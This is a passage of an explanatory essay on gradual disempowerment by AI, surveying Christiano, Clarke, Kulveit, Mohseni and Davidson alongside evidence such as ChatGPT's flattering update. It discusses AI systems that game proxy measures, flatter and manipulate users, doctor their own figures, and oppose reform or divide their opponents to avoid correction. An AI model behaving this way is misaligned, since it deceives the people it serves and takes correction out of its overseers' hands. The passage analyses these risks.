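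Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption also looks less secure than it did in 2025. They cited a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of all working hours. However, Richwine and colleagues found that the share of US hospitals using generative AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Many of those hospitals may use it only for routine tasks such as drafting notes, but notes can influence treatment. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Faster progress would leave institutions less time to adapt, but they might still be able to.

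### Looking for declining resilience

If AI were making a society more fragile, researchers might be able to detect this before a collapse. A system close to a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. In the model above, half the effect of a small shock disappears in about two and a half years when new damage is 5 points a year, but in about five and a half years when new damage is 9 points a year.

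Recovery speed is extremely hard to measure in real societies, according to *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, a study of ancient settlements in the US Southwest. Researchers therefore look for two side effects of slower recovery. Fluctuations grow, and each year resembles the previous one more closely because disturbances take longer to fade.

*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) found these signs in the same region. The study used tree rings in old building timber to count the trees people felled each year over eight centuries. During this time, Pueblo societies went through five major transformations, in which construction fell sharply and ways of life changed. Before four of the five, the fluctuations in tree felling became larger and lasted longer. Drought alone does not explain the transformations,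 because some severe droughts did not lead to one.

This is evidence that societies can become fragile before they change abruptly. But the number of felled trees is an indirect measure of social stability, and most of the transformations were not permanent collapses, since people later began to build again in new styles. The last transformation, in the late 13th century, was the most drastic and the only one without a clear warning. The remaining farmers left the Four Corners area and moved south.

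Other evidence from prehistory suggests that repeated disruptions can make societies stronger. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 154 population declines in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough measure of population. Where declines were more frequent, they were smaller and populations recovered from them better. Part of this pattern may arise simply because a region can have many declines only if its people keep recovering.

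If people learn from failures, the speed of repair in the model, r, should not stay constant. Suppose new damage rises from 5 to 9 points a year, but experience also raises r from 0.4 to 0.6. The largest survivable shock would then fall from 71 to only 63, rather than to 32. AI errors probably have this benefit only when people notice them, as when a scandal leads to better rules and more careful staff.

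Measuring societies' resilience to AI is still at an early stage. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring how vulnerable a country is, how well it could respond to a shock and how well it is preparing for future ones. Possible indicators include tax revenue and the impartiality of public services. In a trial using data on Australia, they could not judge whether the country was resilient enough, because they had no standard for comparison. The trial focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. It also assessed Australia at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether resilience is rising or falling.

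*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends this framework to AI agents and notes that building a technology into critical infrastructure makes society more vulnerable to its failure. A measure designed for slow errors could track how long institutions take to correct a fault after the first credible warning. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule about five years after a lawyer's first challenges. A single delay can't show a trend, but increasingly long delays in similar cases over several decades would be evidence of declining resilience.

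## Dependence on systems that pursue the wrong goal

People could also lose control of AI without any collapse. The first part of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a world in which AI systems run companies, police forces and much of government. The systems do well by their own measures, but those measures are proxies for what people want, and the systems keep optimizing them long after they no longer match it.

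Pursuing the wrong goal is a different problem from accumulating errors. Billing software that raises profits by confusing customers is succeeding at its task, unlike software that overcharges them by accident.

### Getting what you measure

The argument's first premise is that measurable goals are easier to pursue. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano lists several similar pairs:

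| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crimes |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

The second premise is that machine learning widens the gap. Training lets a system try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score best, but this works only when results can be scored. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen the pressures that already push institutions towards easily measured goals.

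Third, companies and governments hand more decisions to these systems because the systems get results. Human discussion about what kind of future to create therefore has less effect on what happens.

Fourth, the proxies diverge from what people want. Companies that maximise profit end up manipulating customers, capturing regulators and stealing. Investors in these companies profit, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces reduce complaints and make the public feel safer by hiding police failures and intimidating those who complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to solve problems, while citizens become less able to see what the problems are.

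The last premise is that by then people can't regain their influence. For a while they choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, this work also becomes too hard for people, so they give it to AI systems that pursue another measurable goal. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at reform.

Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and experts would disagree about whether the new arrangements were worse than ordinary corporate lobbying. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. He calls this "going out with a whimper". In the essay's second part, AI systems that seek influence instead cause a sudden breakdown.

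The essay doesn't make clear how bad this world would be. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, lists possibilities that range from slow extinction to fairly good lives with the help of AI. Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind a world better than today's in some ways, but in which human values are only one of many forces shaping the future. People could therefore live comfortably even though they had permanently lost control.

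### Five routes to lock-in

Christiano says little about why people could not simply change course. Clarke suggests five reasons why they might get stuck.

Competition can keep a bad system in use even when the people in charge know its faults. Clarke's example is a US police department with a biased program for predicting crime. A chief who stops using it may see reported crime rise, which could harm the chief's career. Companies that profit from AI can also capture regulators, gaining enough influence to block or weaken new rules. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, when it faced new regulation.

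It may also be unclear whether anything is wrong. Official figures on health, safety and income would look excellent because AI systems would be optimising those figures. Critics might have no evidence of a problem except a vague sense that life could be better.

Dependence makes it hard to change course. If researchers found that electricity would eventually make the future worse, Clarke expects that society would modify the network or dispute the research, but would be very unlikely to give up electricity. Societies that relied on AI doctors and lawyers would probably close most medical and law schools, so they would also lack trained people to replace the AI systems.

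The AI systems might oppose reform, since it would lower their scores. Even an AI system used by police that tried only to minimise each day's complaints might offer better protection to people who did not complain. A more general system could divide its opponents or cut funding for research into alternatives.

In Clarke's view, competition, captured regulators and ambiguity mostly delay a correction, while dependence and opposition could make it impossible. The AI researcher Rohin Shah largely agreed in a comment on the essay, but questioned the policing example. He wrote that it is not obvious people would be right to prefer more crime, higher costs and human bias to less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke accepted the point but replied that using the algorithm might entrench it and set a precedent for more powerful systems.

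Clarke and Shah also discussed whether people would catch AI systems that manipulate their own measurements. New York's police department used a system called CompStat to track crime and judge officers, which gave officers a reason to record fewer crimes. According to Clarke, reported crime in one year was down by 80%, while officers interviewed later put the real fall at about 40%. People eventually exposed the false figures, but Clarke worried that manipulation would be harder to expose with machine learning. Shah thought AI systems were easier to inspect than human minds. He expected difficulty mainly if a single system replaced a whole institution instead of individual employees.

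### Climate, farming and New Zealand

Clarke looks for historical examples of these routes. Climate change involves competition, lobbying and a long period of scientific uncertainty, though its lasting damage comes from physics rather than an inability to change policy. Farming may have made people less healthy for thousands of years, but farming communities grew larger and displaced hunter-gatherers. Once a community depended on crops, foraging could not feed its larger population, and many foraging skills had been lost.

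The closest parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand, which Shah called a surprisingly good fit. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had a reason to trade with the British for metal tools and guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. But the Māori as a whole lost land and influence. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. When Māori interests later conflicted with their own, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

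However, the comparison fits AI systems with goals of their own better than a program that its owner has set to minimise complaints, because the settlers wanted land and had an army behind them.

Clarke also chose cases in which people got stuck, and suggests that others look for cases in which they did not. One such case is the damage to the ozone layer by chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. Many industries depended on these chemicals, and the companies competing to sell them lobbied against restrictions and disputed the science. Yet governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Cheap substitutes helped, which suggests that the cost of alternatives to an AI system may matter a lot.

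### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, offers a broader explanation of how people could lose influence. People have direct control over institutions through voting and consumer choice, but institutions also serve people because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI can do most of this work, strikes and refusals to obey orders become much less effective.

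The argument covers the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, people could lose their wages and their role in business decisions. In culture, AI systems could produce most of what people read and watch, and ideas that harm people could spread more easily because societies would no longer need a healthy workforce. States could collect taxes from automated companies and give less attention to citizens. Losses in one area could worsen losses in the others, for instance if automated companies used their profits to influence laws.

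Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, so they often have less reason to listen to them. But Norway, which already had good institutions when it found oil, has remained a democracy with strong public services. This suggests that governments do not automatically ignore their people when those people lose economic leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People could at first become richer while controlling a smaller share of the economy. Later, they might no longer be able to afford basic needs, such as food, if more productive uses of land and energy drove up prices. The combined result could harm almost everyone even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

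Groups of people have lost power gradually before. David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned all the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. In a comment on the paper, Matthew Barnett used the same history to argue that a peaceful loss of power need not be bad, since few people today regret the aristocracy's decline. But most people's ancestors were not aristocrats, and they gained from the change. If all humans lost influence to AI systems, there might be no people among those who gained.

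### When both sides gain

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the idea that institutions need people into a mathematical model. People and AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources. Let *s* be how much more productive AI makes the resources in human hands. People are then as well off as they were before AI if they receive a share of 1/s. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. An AI that cares nothing for people gains from cooperation only if it has to give up less than 1 − θ of the resources. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

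1/s < 1 − θ.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive, so people need a quarter of them to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce half its output alone, it could afford to offer people anything up to half, and both sides could gain. If it could produce 80% alone, it would offer at most a fifth. People would then be worse off than before AI, although the AI would still need them for a fifth of its output. (The full condition also requires that the AI can afford whatever share keeps human workers and institutions productive.)

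People have a stronger position if they can punish the AI. If they could destroy a fraction γ of its potential output, the right-hand side would become 1 − θ + γ. In the second case, a γ of 0.1 would raise the AI's best offer to 30%, which is enough. Mohseni assumes that γ shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of its potential output.

Once people have no leverage left, they depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni shows that if the AI's demand for resources has no limit, its care must be closer to perfect as its abilities grow. Even caring systems might not last, because versions that keep more for themselves would spread unless people or institutions reliably penalised them.

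The model makes the argument much clearer, but Mohseni assumes rather than shows that people will lose their leverage, and acknowledges that new kinds of human work could keep appearing. The model also treats AI as a party with its own goals. If AI remains a tool, the people who own it are the other party, and the danger is that they stop needing everyone else.

### All people, or only most of them

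*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Tom Davidson, 2025), the most detailed critique of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of that paper's scenario either need AI systems that don't serve their owners or end with a small group of people in power. If machines do all the work, the income goes to whoever owns them. Governments can tax it, and owners can ask AI systems to invest on their behalf. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what people want are each ten times as likely as all humans losing power while AI systems do what people want.

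Davidson finds it particularly hard to see how national leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power. There are few of them, and if they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn what was happening and could agree to stop it. He also thinks it could be a mistake to withhold decisions from an AI system that is wiser and better motivated than people. Collins (2026) similarly notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that research since the 1950s has found that statistical predictions can beat human judgement in some fields. Refusing to use them would therefore make some decisions worse, but competition could still lead people to rely on them too much.

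Kulveit replied that formal power does not always bring real power. For example, Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Leaders of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it, so AI systems that serve a government faithfully might leave its leaders with little to do but approve the systems' decisions. Kulveit also said that property rights depend on the state, so owning shares would not protect people from a state that had stopped serving them.

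Another participant in the discussion objected to the comparison with kings because English kings did not lose their power so quietly. Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and James II was driven out a generation later. This history may therefore be better evidence for a violent takeover than for a gradual one.

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what it means for an AI system to be aligned. Kulveit says his scenario can happen if systems do what their developers want, but not if they do what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson disagrees about the first case because he expects such systems to warn their owners in time.

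Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from capable AI systems. That time helps only if someone notices the trend, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control over military AI might go undetected until people have already given up their authority.

Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the story and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, AI systems divert more than 99% of what they produce to worthless goals, but people have to use them because they give a small advantage over rivals and anyone who refuses falls behind. People also adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing. Davidson still considers this less likely than a takeover by AI systems that seek power.

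Jedlička objects that this paper, like Kasirzadeh's scenario, leaves out people's resistance. On this view, fear of AI could reshape politics before AI systems are powerful enough to take over most work. That makes a smooth decline less plausible, though the opposition could still fail or choose the wrong targets.

### Earlier tools and early evidence

One objection to Christiano's essay itself is that earlier optimisation tools did no such harm. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the new plan included 200 stock cubes a day. Dantzig gave up and followed a common-sense diet. People often try a new tool on too many problems, then stop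 using it where they notice it fails.

The usual reply is that Dantzig could ignore the recommendation of 500 gallons of vinegar, whereas Christiano's systems act for themselves and run most of the economy. The vinegar recommendation was also obviously bad, without any need for measurement. If a system slightly increased a company's profits by making refunds harder to claim, its owner would have no such obvious sign of a problem.

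A second objection is that there was little sign of Christiano's scenario by 2019, even though machine learning was already widely used. Defenders answered that AI still had a minor effect on the economy. Some also pointed to social media, where algorithms chose posts that people would click on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that these algorithms made users' views more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict.

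Later research gives only limited support to Russell's claim. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political views did not become measurably less polarised. The result fits the idea that the algorithms hold attention well, but does not support the idea that they quickly change people's politics. Three months may, however, be too short to reverse the effects of several years.

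Chatbots provide better evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to users' ratings, which are a proxy for how helpful an answer is.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the potential for such harm rose over time. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than others, so training a model to maximise ratings could make the problem worse. The study measured the potential for harm, not how often users were harmed, and could not establish why that potential rose.

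Events since 2019 therefore answer part of the objection. AI is now very widely used, and proxies have diverged from what people wanted in well-documented cases. The evidence that people can't regain their influence is much weaker, and OpenAI's quick reversal suggests that they can.

### Why measurability, and which steps?

Critics also ask why Christiano singles out measurability when machine learning has other weaknesses. For example, it has often done poorly with little data or on tasks that require understanding causes. One reply is that these weaknesses will probably fade as the technology improves, while the difficulty of training a system to do what people mean could remain. That difficulty is also harder to notice, because a system that is very good at raising the wrong number looks successful, whereas one that lacks data tends to do visibly bad work.

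Modern language models weaken the premise somewhat because they can help with questions that nobody has reduced to a score, such as what makes a good life or how Alice's policies compare with Bob's values. But companies still train these models with scores and ratings, so the models may learn to give answers that only seem helpful.

The researcher Ozzie Gooen complains more generally that both Christiano's essay and *Gradual Disempowerment* are too vague about how each step leads to the next. Gooen can imagine many worlds in which AI systems manage complicated societies better than people do. Inequality might grow in these worlds, but in Gooen's view that would not mean humanity had lost control. Gooen also argues that if some factor decides whether things go well, such as how wise the most widely used AI systems are, researchers should be able to name and track it.

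Work published in 2026 partly concedes the point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain of causes in which AI systems direct public resources to whatever attracts attention, making human deliberation look slow and expensive. In this account, institutions then cut back on deliberation, and people lose the skills they would need to object. The proposal is specific enough to criticise, but each step needs its own evidence.

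In one of the new models, Mohseni identifies two quantities to watch: how much AI systems could produce without people, and how much loss people could cause them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system that can only talk. The system gains influence as the person stops questioning its answers. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but that result becomes less reliable as the user's trust grows. Researchers could check this by measuring how often people reject bad advice after a week, a month and a year of use.

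Such models address the criticism that the argument is vague well, but they don't resolve doubts about whether the steps will happen. Nobody has yet measured Mohseni's θ for a real economy, and doing so would be hard because a company that replaces its own workers may still depend on people at its suppliers, in the courts and at the power station.

### From everyday errors to lasting dependence

Ordinary AI errors in customer service and hospitals mostly support Christiano's early premises. Companies count closed cases instead of solved problems, and a widely used health algorithm predicted costs instead of needs. These cases show that organisations readily adopt convenient proxies and can overlook for years how they differ from the real goal, but not that people lose the power to choose a better one. In the health case, the manufacturer helped retrain the algorithm after researchers found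 the problem.

Plain mistakes may even delay dependence, as they did at Starbucks and Klarna. A company is more likely to dismiss its experts and lose the means to replace a system if that system performs well for years. A system that rarely makes mistakes but pursues a slightly wrong goal could therefore be more dangerous than one that makes them often.

Errors could still contribute indirectly. An office whose checkers grow complacent about mistakes will probably also overlook a badly chosen goal, because catching either problem requires comparing the system's results with what people needed. However, Christiano suggests that if people fix each small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to reduce their dependence. This is speculative, and it would be a poor reason to leave errors uncorrected, since people also learn from small failures.

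*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that depending on AI to make decisions does not necessarily disempower people. That depends on whether they can still, in practice, use working institutions to challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI systems. For example, a patient does not need to control a hospital's software if a doctor or a court can overrule it.

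Suppose a hospital group learns that its discharge software shortens stays by sending some patients home too early. If managers can change the software's goal within a few months, the case is one more example of a bad proxy. It would be evidence for Christiano's last premise if they wanted to change the goal but could not, because no staff remembered how to plan discharges, every supplier sold software with the same goal, and insurers refused to pay for longer stays. Some of these obstacles have appeared separately in hospitals and customer service, but there seems to be no documented case in which they combined to make correction impossible.
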